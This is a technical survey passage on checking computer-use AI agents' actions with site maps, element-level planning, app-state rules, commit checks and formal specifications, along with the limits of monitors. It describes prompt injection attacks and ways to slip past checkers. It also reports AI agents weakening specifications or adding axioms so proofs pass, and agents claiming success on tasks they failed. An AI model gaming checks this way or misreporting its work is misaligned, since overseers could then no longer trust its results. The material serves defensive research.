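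Work on the browser cannot reveal what the server does, so the site's owner has to cooperate. Meng and colleagues propose that owners publish an "agent sitemap", which would list the requests a site accepts and explain what each one means. They expect owners to do this to protect their users, and because many already publish similar files, such as robots.txt, which gives instructions to search engines. Iqbal is more sceptical, because websites have been slow to adopt even established security measures.

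A sitemap also relies on the owner to describe the site correctly. If the webmail company describes "Remove" as reversible and it isn't, the checker will allow the click and Ana will lose the message. The description becomes part of the trusted base, like the effects that tools declare in *Agenra*. Owners would also have to update it whenever they made a relevant change to the server.

The arguments about identical pages and identical screenshots concern what is possible in principle, but they apply only to a checker that has no other information. For the shop that the agent is building in /srv/shop, Ana can read the server's code, query its database before a click and prevent updates while the agent works, so the main obstacle is the effort of building the model. She can do none of this for her webmail, so a formal check of "Remove" has to rely on what the company tells her.

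## How computer-use agents are checked without such a model

Nobody can tell from the browser alone what a click will do on a remote server, so researchers try to check actions at some other point where their meaning is easier to determine. Some of these checks guarantee, under certain assumptions, that particular actions cannot cross a stated boundary, whatever the AI model outputs. Others only make errors rarer, usually because an AI model makes part of the decision.

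The difference matters most under prompt injection, an attack in which the agent follows instructions contained in the text of a web page.

| System | What it checks | Where the meaning comes from | What still holds if a page hijacks the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CELLMATE | HTTP requests | A map of the site's requests | Requests that the policy forbids stay blocked |
| INTACT | Steps on page elements | The web's own rules | Steps on third-party elements wait for the user's consent |
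| VeriSafe Agent | An app's state | The app's developers | Very little, because the agent chooses which actions get the strict check |
| CommitJIT | Steps that change stored data | Task documents and written policies | Fixed checks on such things as names and amounts |

### Reading the requests

CELLMATE, which Meng and colleagues built as a Chrome extension, intercepts the requests that an agent's browser session sends. It looks up each one in the agent sitemap, the site's list of what its requests mean. In a sample sitemap for Amazon, one entry labels requests to a certain checkout address as `PlaceOrder`. A policy then allows the action, denies it, or allows it only under a condition, such as a total of at most $50.

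A request with a clear meaning may still lack the information that a rule needs. The total of an Amazon order appears only on the checkout page, so the extension copies it and keeps it until the agent sends the order. If the agent orders before the page has updated, the copy may be out of date. The sample map also identifies the total as the fourth line of the order summary, so the extension could check the wrong number if Amazon added a line above it. A limit of $50 permits two orders of $49, so CELLMATE can also count orders.

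CELLMATE uses a language model to choose the policies for each task. The model sees the user's request and a list of ready-made policies, but no web content, so a malicious page can't influence the choice. All three models that Meng and colleagues tested picked the right policies for more than 94% of tasks in each category. On 32 shopping tasks that also needed a value, such as a price limit, they got everything right in 81% to 97% of cases. The user confirms the selection before the agent starts, but if the user overlooks a mistake, CELLMATE will enforce the wrong policy.

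To test CELLMATE's enforcement, the researchers used WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. The benchmark's own attacks rarely succeeded against the models tested, so the researchers assumed the attacker had already taken over the agent. They wrote scripts that directly pursued all 12 of WASP's attack goals on GitLab, such as deleting projects and stealing access tokens, while the policy allowed only reading and writing issues. CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks.

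This result is expected from the design, because every goal required a request that the policy forbade. WASP's attacks on Reddit mostly use legitimate actions, such as posting a comment, for phishing or harassment. CELLMATE doesn't check what a comment contains, so the researchers left those attacks out.

The extension adds little delay. Eleven page navigations on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it, 7.25% longer with a map of 100 entries, and 15% longer with 300.

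CELLMATE's guarantee covers requests that the extension intercepts and the map describes correctly. It excludes WebSockets, open connections over which many sites exchange live updates in their own formats. Meng and colleagues say that an incomplete map leaves users no worse off than they are today, which implies that a harmful request missing from the map could go through.

It is unclear who would write the maps. Meng and colleagues compare writing them to documenting a programming interface, and suggest that trusted outsiders could help site owners. The researchers wrote 51 entries for GitLab by hand, using the part of its public code that connects each address to a function. Outsiders can't do this for Ana's webmail, because the server's code is private. Site owners have a reason to stop hijacked agents from damaging accounts, but a shop has less reason to help its customers cap their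 spending.

### Limiting each step to what an element can do

Iqbal's system, INTACT, relies on the web's own rules about elements and needs no map from the site. Under these rules, a link opens a page, a text field accepts typing, and a heading outside any link can't be used to do anything.

A conventional agent gives its AI model the whole page, so text in one part of the page can change what the model does in another. In one of Iqbal's examples, the user asks the agent to open insurer A's quote on a page that compares insurance quotes. An attacker has added a note with instructions for AI assistants to open insurer B's quote instead, and a conventional planner opens B's.

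INTACT shows the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a log of earlier steps that contains no page text. The model outputs whether the task needs that element and, if so, whether to click, type or select. When the element is the attacker's note, the model can propose only a step on the note itself, which ordinary code rejects because the note has nothing to click. INTACT also prompts the user before any step on a third party's element.

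Iqbal inserted attacks into copies of 1,091 real web pages and simulated an easily persuaded agent by telling the model to obey any instructions it found. The conventional planner followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT's planner, 12.8% got through, and these would at most have led to a request for the user's consent.

The planner failed to stop 8 of the 545 attacks in which the attacker wrote text telling the agent to act on some other element. It failed to stop 132 of the 546 in which the attacker directed the agent to the attacker's own element, mostly because the model proposed clicking a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form. A user asked for consent might approve the click for the same reason. Such requests would be infrequent, though, since 979 of the 1,091 tasks would have needed no consent on the unmodified pages.

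Showing the model so little also makes it less capable. It can't find the cheapest of several flights, for example, if each price is in a different element. Iqbal puts the loss at 3.7% of tasks, those where a judge found only the conventional planner's choice of elements suitable. This is weak evidence, because the judge was the same language model as the planner, it was undecided on a third of the plans, and nobody carried out the steps. The judge also rated 10% of INTACT's plans clearly unsuitable, compared with 4.9% of the conventional ones. Planning took a median of 83 seconds instead of 2.5, although Iqbal estimates that calling the model in parallel would reduce this to 12.5.

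INTACT's guarantee assumes that scripts on the page don't tamper with its tracking code, which runs alongside them. It also assumes the site is honest, so it trusts whatever the site's own server and scripts deliver. If the webmail company's script displays a malicious email, a link in that email counts as the company's own, and the agent could click it without asking Ana. The agent could also click the company's "Remove" button. INTACT limits how far an attacker's text can influence the agent, but it doesn't check whether a click would break Ana's rule.

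### Checking the state of an app

App developers know what their buttons do. Lee, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, make use of this in VeriSafe Agent, a system for phone apps. Developers declare the facts that matter, such as a restaurant's name or the time of a booking, and how each button would change them. A language model translates the user's instruction into rules about these facts. "Reserve restaurant R before 7 PM" leads to this rule:

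> name = R and date = today and time < 19:00 and available = true → Reserve

When the agent taps a button, the system works out how the tap would change the declared facts and tests the rules before the app's code runs. This is similar to the check on Ana's disk, but it uses the developers' declarations instead of the file-system model.

Lee and colleagues tested VeriSafe Agent on 300 instructions for 18 apps. They paired half the instructions with actions that carried them out and half with actions that didn't. The system judged between 94.3% and 98.33% of the pairs correctly. The higher figure is for a version that already had a list of the facts relevant to each instruction. That version rejected 2.7% of the correct pairs and accepted 0.7% of the wrong ones.

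The system also helped an agent complete more tasks. Without help, the agent completed 10 of 25 harder tasks. With feedback on which conditions it had yet to meet, it completed 9 of the other 15, and 13 when it also had the list of relevant facts. Feedback from language models that reviewed each action didn't help it complete any of the 15. The agent and the reviewers used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer agents may gain less.

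These figures are error rates, not a guarantee. The logic is exact, but a language model writes the rules and can misread the instruction. The agent also labels its own critical actions. VeriSafe Agent blocks a critical action until every condition holds, but for any other action it only gives a warning and allows the action if the agent tries again, so a hijacked agent could avoid the block by leaving off the label. The researchers labelled the app screens by hand because they had no access to the source code, so the tests don't measure how accurate developers' declarations would be.

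*OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Formal Verifier" for phone agents, but despite its name, the verifier has no model of what an action will do next. It compares hashes of file details before and after each step and searches the screen for sensitive words and patterns, such as card numbers. A changed hash shows that something altered a file, but not whether the user wanted the change. The verifier may still be useful as an alarm. Combined with an AI judge, it improved detection by 10% to 30% over earlier methods.

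### Checking only the steps that change something

Any system that checks every step can suffer from an accumulation of false alarms. Let ε be the probability that a checker wrongly stops a harmless step, and suppose that its errors are independent. In a run of T harmless steps, the probability of at least one false alarm is:

> 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

Abrich calculates the effect of a 5% false-alarm rate per step on a run of 25 steps. If the agent does nothing wrong, the probability that all 25 steps pass is 0.95²⁵, or about 27.7%, so the checker stops about 72.3% of such runs.

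Abrich's system, CommitJIT, therefore checks only steps that change stored data, such as saving a record or sending a message. With three such steps in a run, a 5% false-alarm rate per step would stop 14.3% of harmless runs. Skipping the other steps loses no protection against harmful changes if the system recognises every step that makes one. This is hard on the web, where even typing in a search box can send data to a server.

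Before a step that changes state, CommitJIT applies fixed rules that check, for example, that names and amounts come from the documents for the task and that the step follows written policies. These rules apply whatever the AI model outputs, but they cover only the conditions they test. After the step, CommitJIT looks for evidence in the application that the right data was saved. If something is wrong, the agent gets up to two attempts to repair it before a person takes over. Because this second check runs after the step, it can detect a mistaken payment but can't prevent it.

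Abrich's main measure is silent errors, where an agent reports success although it failed the task or broke a policy. In 52 runs of healthcare administration tasks, CommitJIT reduced the share of runs with silent errors from 61.5% to 1.9%. But the share that ended in a confirmed, correct result also fell, from 38.5% to 11.5%. CommitJIT handed 45 of the 52 runs to a person, including 17 that the agent had done correctly.

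Silent errors have to be read together with confirmed completions, because a checker that hands over every task makes no silent errors. CommitJIT handed over all 12 tasks in a clinical test. On 20 tasks that tempt agents to misbehave, silent errors fell from seven to one while confirmed completions stayed at 12. On 16 tasks in business software, silent errors fell from five to none and confirmed completions rose from 11 to 13, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

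The second version of Abrich's paper, from December 2026, withdraws a result from the first. The first version reported that after a crash, agents without CommitJIT entered a record twice in 10 of 16 runs with one AI model and 11 of 16 with another, while agents with it never did. But the agents without CommitJIT had seen only the page's controls and links, so they often couldn't tell that they had already saved the record. When Abrich let all the agents read the page's text, none made a duplicate in 32 runs, with or without CommitJIT. The remaining benefit of CommitJIT was fewer calls to the AI model, 100 instead of 280. Abrich's company sells services based on the software, so independent tests would be valuable.

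### Typed interfaces for websites

A website could also provide tools for agents to call. Under a proposal called WebMCP, a page registers each tool with a name, a description and typed inputs. In a demonstration on Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* page, a tool called `bookSlot` takes a date, a time, a name and an email address, and the agent calls it instead of searching for the right button. A checker could then apply policies to typed calls, as Amazon's gateway does with Cedar.

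In late 2026, WebMCP was still an experiment that Chrome and Edge offered through origin trials, in which site owners register to try an unfinished feature with real visitors. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) reports that the Chrome trial runs through version 156 and that ChatGPT's built-in browser also supports WebMCP. *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (Microsoft, 2026) explains how to join the Edge trial. *WebMCP in 2026* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that Firefox and Safari had not committed to it by late August.

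The draft specification, *WebMCP*, comes from the Web Machine Learning Community Group. It is not a standard of W3C, the main standards body for the web, and is not on W3C's standards track. W3C's architecture reviewers had not yet delivered their response by a meeting on 20 August, according to the minutes (W3C, 2026).

Site owners would have to write the tools, which raises the same problem as CELLMATE's maps. Meng and colleagues doubted that many sites would offer typed interfaces soon, noting that it took about two decades for most sites to adopt TLS. In *Intent to Experiment*, which announced the trial, the Chrome team expects owners to write tools for their "high-value workflows". A webmail company might therefore offer a tool for searching messages but none for deleting them, and an agent that needed to delete one would have to go back to clicking.

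WebMCP alone does not guarantee what effects a tool will have. The unofficial guide *WebMCP* explains that each tool is a function that runs in the page with the user's session, so it can do whatever the page can do. Advertisers' scripts often have the same authority, so they could presumably register tools too.

If a browser blocked clicks and typing and let the agent act only through tools, a checker could guarantee that Ana's agent never calls a tool named `deleteMessage`. But the webmail company would still determine whether a tool named `archiveMessage` keeps the message.

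## Building a model where none exists, and what it costs

Ana's checker needs a description of her shell, her file system and every program her agent starts. For most of those programs, nobody has written a formal model. There are four ways to get one:

| How to build the model | Effort | Product | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write it by hand | Months or years of expert work | An exact description | The author leaves out behaviour they didn't know about |
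| Derive it from source code | Hours or days of computing | A description of what the code does | Bugs in the code pass for correct behaviour |
| Mine it from manuals and recorded runs | Many trial runs and some review | A draft description | Rare behaviour is missing |
| Have an AI write it and a proof checker test it | Days to months of agent time | A description with a proof | The proof is correct, but the description is wrong or empty |

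### Writing it by hand

SibylFS, Smoosh and SaSh's command specifications are all hand-written. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) already called specification the new bottleneck and cited about three symbols of annotation for every symbol of code for Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor.

Someone also has to prove that the software follows the description. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, measured 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and two other large software proofs. The length of a proof grew with the square of the length of the statement it proved. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for proof engineering*, had found that the work, in person-weeks, grows in proportion to the length of the proof. If S is the length of a specification and c is a constant, this suggests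 a rule of thumb:

> effort = c × S²

In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on the blog microkerneldude, Heiser uses the rule to argue for small modules. Suppose a system has a 1,000-line specification that an engineer can split into ten equal parts:

| Design | Calculation | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| One module, 1,000 lines | c × 1,000² | 1,000,000c |
| Ten modules, 100 lines each | 10 × c × 100² | 100,000c |
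| Ten modules, 150 lines each | 10 × c × 150² | 225,000c |

The split reduces the effort to a tenth. But the specifications must also describe how the modules use each other, and if that adds 50 lines to each one, the effort rises to more than a fifth of the original. The engineer must then prove that the modules work together. Heiser calls this calculation vastly over-simplified, and doubts that splitting would help with seL4 itself, where almost everything depends on everything else. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives the rule as a reason for building LionsOS from small components, since a whole operating system would be too expensive at a cost like seL4's, about $350 per line of code.

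The measurements come from proofs in Isabelle that predate AI agents, so the rule may not hold for automatic provers or for agents.

### Deriving it from source code

A description derived from source code can be very complete but can also repeat the code's mistakes. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from a C compiler that Anthropic built with Claude Code. One function decides whether a word is a keyword of the C language. To save time, it first rejects any word that doesn't begin with one of 16 characters. The letter n isn't among them, so the function wrongly rejects the keyword `nullptr`. When an AI model wrote a specification from this function alone, it described the early rejection as correct behaviour, so checking the function against that specification would not reveal the bug.

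FM-Agent therefore looks first at the code that calls a function, which shows what the rest of the program expects from it. For the keyword function, this produced the correct requirement that it recognise every reserved keyword. FM-Agent then goes through the function block by block and has a language model write in English what must be true after each block. If the outcome doesn't match the specification, FM-Agent writes a test for the whole program and reports a bug only if the test triggers it.

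FM-Agent found 522 new bugs in four AI-written systems with 277,000 lines in total. This took about two days and 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In the C compiler, it found 339 bugs, while a simpler version that took its specifications from the code and asked the AI directly for a verdict found 57. Because the two versions differ in both their specifications and their method of checking, the comparison doesn't show how much the calling code helped. FM-Agent is also unsound, because it relies on a language model's reasoning, which can miss bugs.

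Predicting the results of an agent's actions requires a model of how the software actually behaves, including its bugs. If Ana's agent compiles a file that contains `nullptr`, and a bug makes her compiler reject it, the model should predict that rejection, whatever the compiler's developers intended.

### Mining manuals and recorded runs

Specification mining infers a description of a program's behavior from its documentation or past runs, so it doesn't need the source code. To mine a specification of `rm`, a tool could run the command in hundreds of small directories, compare each directory before and after, and keep the rules that held every time, such as "if `rm` succeeds, the named file is gone".

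A rule mined from runs covers only what happened in those runs, so a mined model tends to leave out possible outcomes, and a sound check can't rely on it. Manuals can fill some gaps, and where a manual and the runs disagree, a person at least knows which part of the model to check.

In 2025, Lazarek, Jung and colleagues proposed combining manuals and trial runs to model shell commands, but they gave no measured error rate. In *Sharpen the Spec, Cut the Code*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) similarly plan to have an AI draft specifications of Linux's ext4 file system from its documentation or source code.

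### Writing the description before the software

SysSpec, built by Liu and colleagues, avoids the need to model existing code by having language models generate the file system from a specification that a developer writes. The specification is in structured English. It states the conditions that must hold before and after each function runs, the services each module expects from others, and separate rules for locks. It is precise where it needs to be, for example in defining a file's size after a write as the larger of the old size and the position where the write ends.

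The generated file system has 45 modules and about 4,300 lines of C. It failed 64 of 754 standard tests, all because of missing features. With the two strongest AI models tested, SysSpec produced every module correctly. One of those models got only 81.8% of the modules right from ordinary descriptions, even when it could read the correct code of neighbouring modules. In a trial with four students, adding a feature took 1.5 hours with SysSpec and 4.5 hours by hand.

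These results come from tests rather than proofs, and the file system runs in memory and doesn't handle crashes. *OSFoundry* (2026) applies a similar approach to a whole bootable operating system, also without proofs. A checker can't calculate next states from structured English, so someone would still have to translate the specification into logic and prove that the code follows it.

### Proofs written by AI

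AI agents have made that last step much cheaper. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models could prove 38% of a sample of theorems from the FSCQ file system. In 2026, agents directed by Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote about 1.27 million lines of definitions and proofs in 102 days to verify the 6,657 lines of the xv6 kernel. The researchers paid less than $3,000 for AI subscriptions, plus rent for several machines. They also typed 6,058 prompts, so the project still took a lot of expert attention.

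Agents have worked on other kinds of systems software too:

- **A compiler.** *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how agents moved the core of CompCert, a verified C compiler, from one proof assistant to another in six weeks. The result has 391,963 lines and includes the theorem that the compiler translates correctly. People had already found the original proof.
- **A library.** *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) covers parts of a compression library. Memory safety is much narrower than correct decompression, yet checking one proof file could take hours and 20 GB of memory.
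- **Compiled smart contracts.** In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026), agents proved that programs for the Ethereum blockchain follow short specifications, whichever compiler produced them. Several proofs needed only one prompt.
- **Small new programs.** With *Djinnlang* (2026), a person writes only the specification, and an AI writes the code and proof. Three programs cost about $360, plus $666 to make them faster. One specification of 81 lines took six hours and $236.

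Costs vary too much to predict the price of a new project. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 goals would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million at one agent's average of $12.60 per problem. *ProofCoder* (2026) reports much lower costs on 80 fairly hard lemmas for a method that writes each proof in one piece. The method had a 39% success rate at $0.97 per lemma with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a 60% success rate at $0.18 per lemma with the newer GPT-6 Sol. At $0.18 per goal, the seL4 estimate would fall to between $13,000 and $25,000, but 40% of the goals might remain unproved.

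### A correct proof about the wrong thing

A proof checker tests whether a proof establishes a statement, but not whether the statement is the one people wanted. Heiser's post gives the example of a sorting function whose specification requires only that it return a list of integers of the right length in increasing order. A function that ignores the input values and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies that specification.

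Similarly, agents working on xv6 had proved a theorem about crash recovery that assumed the machine restarted after every crash with a fresh copy of the original disk, so the theorem never covered the disk that the crash left behind. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that Kaashoek and Zeldovich hadn't read in full. They learned of it when they asked whether any work was unfinished, and the final proof fixes it. In another case, an agent trying to verify a function hadn't noticed that the function had a bug. The agent changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement that the proof checker accepts without proof.

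Kaashoek and Zeldovich limit such risks by listing the axioms behind the main theorem and by making that theorem cover the whole system. If the specification of an inner function is too weak, the main proof fails. To understand what the main theorem means, a person has to read about 4,600 lines of definitions and the 21,000-line model of the processor.

Even a careful reader can miss an error in the model of the hardware. If the model allows behavior that the hardware doesn't, the proof may fail, which prompts someone to investigate. The project found a mistake in the official model of RISC-V processors this way. The model let one processor core restore a memory mapping that another had just removed. But if the model leaves out behavior that the hardware allows, the proof becomes easier and may not expose the error. The project's first disk model carried out requests in order, whereas the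 emulator that xv6 runs on could reorder them. Conformance testing revealed this and 34 other discrepancies, and the researchers had to revise their proofs about the disk driver.

### The pipeline behind the PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney used a seven-phase pipeline of language models to verify the agent framework PocketFlow. The pipeline maps the routes through the agent's graph of steps, infers the types at the interface, writes the specification and proof, checks that they are not vacuous, runs Dafny, classifies any failure, and repairs the proof.

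An AI that reads the code first might write a safety property that merely repeats what the code does, and the code would then satisfy it automatically. The pipeline prevents this with an information barrier. The AI model that writes the property receives only the interface description and a general template. Let P be the property, C the code, R the description and template, and θ the AI model's weights. Then the mutual information is zero:

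> I(P; C | R, θ) = 0

The code can influence the property through R, because the pipeline works out the interface description from the code. Once R and θ are fixed, the code has no further influence on the property, even though a later step reads the code to build the detailed model.

Before the final proof attempt, the specification has to pass three gates:

1. **Resolution:** Dafny must be able to parse the specification and check its types within 30 seconds.
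2. **Vacuity:** The pipeline removes nearly all of the invariant (the condition that every step must preserve) and empties the proofs. Dafny must reject the result. If it doesn't, the specification demands almost nothing.
3. **Discrimination:** An AI adds a plausible modelling mistake to the proof file, and Dafny must reject that version too.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on two agents, with and without the barrier. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, and every specification passed all three gates.

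One of those specifications was partly empty. The second agent searched documents before answering, and the template had no fields for some of what it did. Without the barrier, the AI detected the mismatch and left the corresponding template field blank. A rule such as "every recorded path lies in the workspace" is true if the record is always empty, so Dafny accepted it. The gates did not catch this because they test the invariant rather than each safety rule. With the barrier, the AI used the template's field as a stand-in for the agent's own, so the rule still applied to something. This is some evidence for the barrier, but it comes from a single agent. For the first agent, whose actions matched the template, neither version produced a property that merely repeated the code. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each rule applies to something in at least one reachable state.

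### Who keeps the model up to date

Real systems change constantly. Liu and colleagues counted 3,157 changes to ext4 over about 20 years, roughly three a week, and 82.4% of them were bug fixes or maintenance. One feature, fast commits, took nine changes to add and about 80 more to fix and tidy it up. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who argued in 1979 that the "discontinuous nature of programming" would be fatal to verification. A small edit to a program can invalidate a large part of its proof.

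Agents can now do much of the proof repair. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times to match new versions of xv6. Any edit can shift addresses throughout the compiled kernel, but the median update took an agent 35 minutes and needed two prompts from the researchers. The slowest took 12.2 hours, partly because the new code added a check, which changed the specification. Adapting the proof to a corrected processor model took 10.9 hours.

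When behaviour changes, someone has to decide whether the new specification is acceptable. An agent that is allowed to edit both the specification and the proof can make a failing proof pass by weakening the specification. This happened early in the xv6 project, so the researchers put specifications and proofs in separate files and told agents which ones to change.

FM-Agent automates more of this decision. It reads the developer's stated goal, for example in the note attached to a change, selects functions whose specifications may need updating, and has a language model revise those specifications. The selection relies on text similarity and a language model, so it can miss a function. With SysSpec, developers change the specification first and then regenerate the code, so the specification stays current as long as nobody edits the code directly.

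Ana can't impose such a routine on the people who write her software. They know what each release changes, so they are best placed to maintain its model, but they may have no reason to publish one. If an update arrives without a new model, she can keep running the old version of the program, at the risk of missing a security fix. If she installs the update, her checker should treat the program as unknown and allow it to run only in a sandbox.

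## Writing the safety rule and deciding whether an action meets it

A model predicts what an action will do, but someone still has to write a rule defining which results are unacceptable. The checker then has to decide whether every possible result obeys that rule. Both steps have limits that a better model would not remove.

### From a wish to a statement over states

Ana wants the agent not to lose her work. Her original rule protects only the names of her files, but she could make it stricter:

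| What every step must preserve | Harm it still allows | Harmless action it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Every pathname under /home/ana | Emptying the thesis | Renaming a file |
| The contents of every file there | Deleting work she keeps elsewhere | Fixing a typo at her request |
| Every saved version of every file there | Giving all her files random names | Discarding an old draft |

To write the last version in symbols, let K(s) be the set of all file contents in /home/ana or in a backup store in state s. The rule is:

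> K(s) ⊆ K(s′)

Everything in K before the step must still be in K afterwards. The agent can now fix a typo if it first copies the old thesis to the store. By induction, no saved version ever disappears, so the store can only grow, and once the disk is full, the agent can't save any more versions. Ana could let versions expire after 30 days, but the model would then need a clock, and a mistake she noticed after the old version expired could be permanent.

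The formula also leaves out part of what Ana meant. It doesn't cover text she has typed but not saved, or mail on a remote server. If the agent gave every file a random name, K would stay the same, but she would consider her work lost because she couldn't find it.

### Rules about order

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G a means that a holds in every state from now on, F a means that a holds in some later state, and a U b means that a holds at least until b becomes true. Let d mean "the agent deletes the old website" and b mean "a backup of it exists". Ana's rule that the backup must come first is:

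> (!d U b) | G !d

The symbol ! means "not" and | means "or". The rule is met if the agent deletes nothing until a backup exists, or if it never deletes the site. Without the second half, an agent that did nothing would break the rule, because U also requires b to happen eventually.

A checker can enforce this formula by adding one bit to the state to record whether b has ever been true, and refusing the deletion while the bit is 0. But the bit never returns to 0, so if Ana edits the site after the backup, the formula still allows the deletion, and she loses her edits. A better rule would allow the deletion only if the current version is backed up.

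### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that watch a program run and can only stop it. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

1. Each run obeys or breaks the rule by itself, whatever happens in other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing later can repair it.
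3. Every run that breaks the rule does so at some definite step.

A liveness property such as "the agent eventually finishes" fails the third condition. The rule "the agent's messages reveal nothing about the thesis" fails the first, because whether a message reveals something depends on what the agent would have sent if the thesis had been different. Checking this rule therefore requires comparing two runs, as the confidentiality proof for Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine does. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "no messages after reading the thesis", but that rule will also block harmless messages.

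Even a rule that meets all three conditions may be unenforceable. For example, no monitor can guarantee that the agent answers within five seconds, because a monitor can't stop time from passing.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that monitors can enforce more rules if they can do more than stop a program. For example, a monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce "every payment has a receipt" if the receipt may come after the payment. A monitor that can delay actions could hold the payment until the agent produces the receipt, then release both.

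### Translating rules with language models

Few people can write such formulas, so many projects use language models to translate rules from English into formulas. Dantas and colleagues call this translation the bottleneck in making agents safe. They cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language had the right meaning.

Those figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave models English descriptions of toy problems, such as stacking blocks, and asked for the starting state and goal in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). They converted each translation and a correct version into graphs of objects and facts, then checked whether the graphs matched. GPT-4o's translations were valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases and solvable in 94.4%, but described the right problem in only 24.8%. The 34.2% came from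 Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on the task.

These numbers are a poor guide to how well models can translate safety rules in late 2026. They concern planning problems, and many of the errors were type declarations that the supplied vocabulary didn't allow. The models tested are also old. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested newer ones on about 60 Planetarium problems each. GPT-5.5 got 93.2% right on the first attempt and Claude Opus 4.7 got 96.7%, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini got 18.3%.

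In a richer version of PDDL that adds time and quantities, the two strong models' translations matched the reference exactly in only 7% to 25% of cases. Exact matching also rejects some correct translations, so the true accuracy is probably higher. An AI reviewer may miss the remaining errors. The researchers checked 24 of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on translations and agreed with 13.

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, used goals closer to what Ana might write. Employees of their company, most of them new to PDDL, wrote 90 goals in plain English. Six LLMs from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of them correctly. The vocabulary provided couldn't express 45 of the goals, but each LLM still wrote formulas for two to four of them. This kind of error is dangerous in a safety rule. If the formal model of Ana's disk can't mark files as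 important, any formula for "don't delete anything important" must express a different rule.

A wrong formula can also look right. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents. The best, GPT 5.2, was right 83% of the time on the first attempt. But across all six models, only 17% of attempts succeeded on a requirement that allowed manual override except under two conditions. A typical answer was:

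> G((a & !e & !h) -> X p)

Here, a means that automatic control is active, e and h are the two exceptions, p means that override is permitted, and X means "in the next state". If an exception applies, the left side is false, so the implication is true whether or not override is permitted. The formula therefore forbids nothing in the cases the requirement was meant to restrict. Similarly, the rule "if a file is outside /home/ana, the agent may delete it" doesn't forbid the agent from deleting files inside that directory.

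A program can find some mistakes in safety rules by comparing the rules with the tools they govern. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. Some of its draft rules blocked the tool that would have satisfied them, and others referred to inputs that the tool didn't have. The compiler repaired or rejected 37% of draft rules for an airline and 13% for a shop. It also replays recorded sessions to find rules that block legitimate work. During development, one set of rules blocked 95.9% of the calls in successful tasks.

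*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports that rules translated automatically into Cedar covered much more of a written medical policy than earlier hand-coded rules did. This wider coverage doesn't show that each rule has the right meaning.

### Why no checker can be exact

Suppose Ana has a correct rule, and the agent proposes to run a script. In 1953, Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can answer any non-trivial question about what programs compute, if it has to be right for every program. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. "Will this script delete the thesis?" is such a question, as this script shows:

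```
simulate(P)
delete("/home/ana/thesis.tex")
```

The first line of the script simulates a program P without touching the disk, and the script deletes the thesis only if P finishes. A checker that was right about every script could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

Strictly, these theorems concern machines with unlimited memory. A laptop with 16 GB of memory has a finite number of states, but that number is about 2 to the power of 137 billion, too many to search exhaustively. Despite the theorems, a checker can still be right about many scripts, or be sound by refusing those it can't decide.

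Permissions alone can cause the same problem. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman describe a system's permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands test for certain rights, then add or remove rights, rows and columns. The paper proves that no algorithm can determine, for every set of commands, whether some sequence of them could put a given right in a cell where it doesn't belong. Because commands can add rows and columns without limit, the table can imitate the memory of any computer, and the right reaches the wrong cell only if the imitated program finishes.

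Simpler rules for passing on rights make the question easy to answer. In the take-grant model, programs and objects are points in a graph, and arrows show which rights each has over another. A program with the "take" right over another can copy any right the other has, and a program with the "grant" right over another can give it any right the first program has. Programs can also create new objects and give up rights.

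Suppose the agent can grant rights to a build tool, a backup program can take rights from that tool, and the backup program can write to the thesis. The agent seems unable to get this write access, since it can't take anything from either program. But if the backup program cooperates, five steps are enough:

1. The agent creates an object N, with take and grant rights over it.
2. The agent gives the build tool the grant right over N.
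3. The backup program takes that right from the build tool.
4. The backup program grants N its own right to write to the thesis.
5. The agent takes that right from N.

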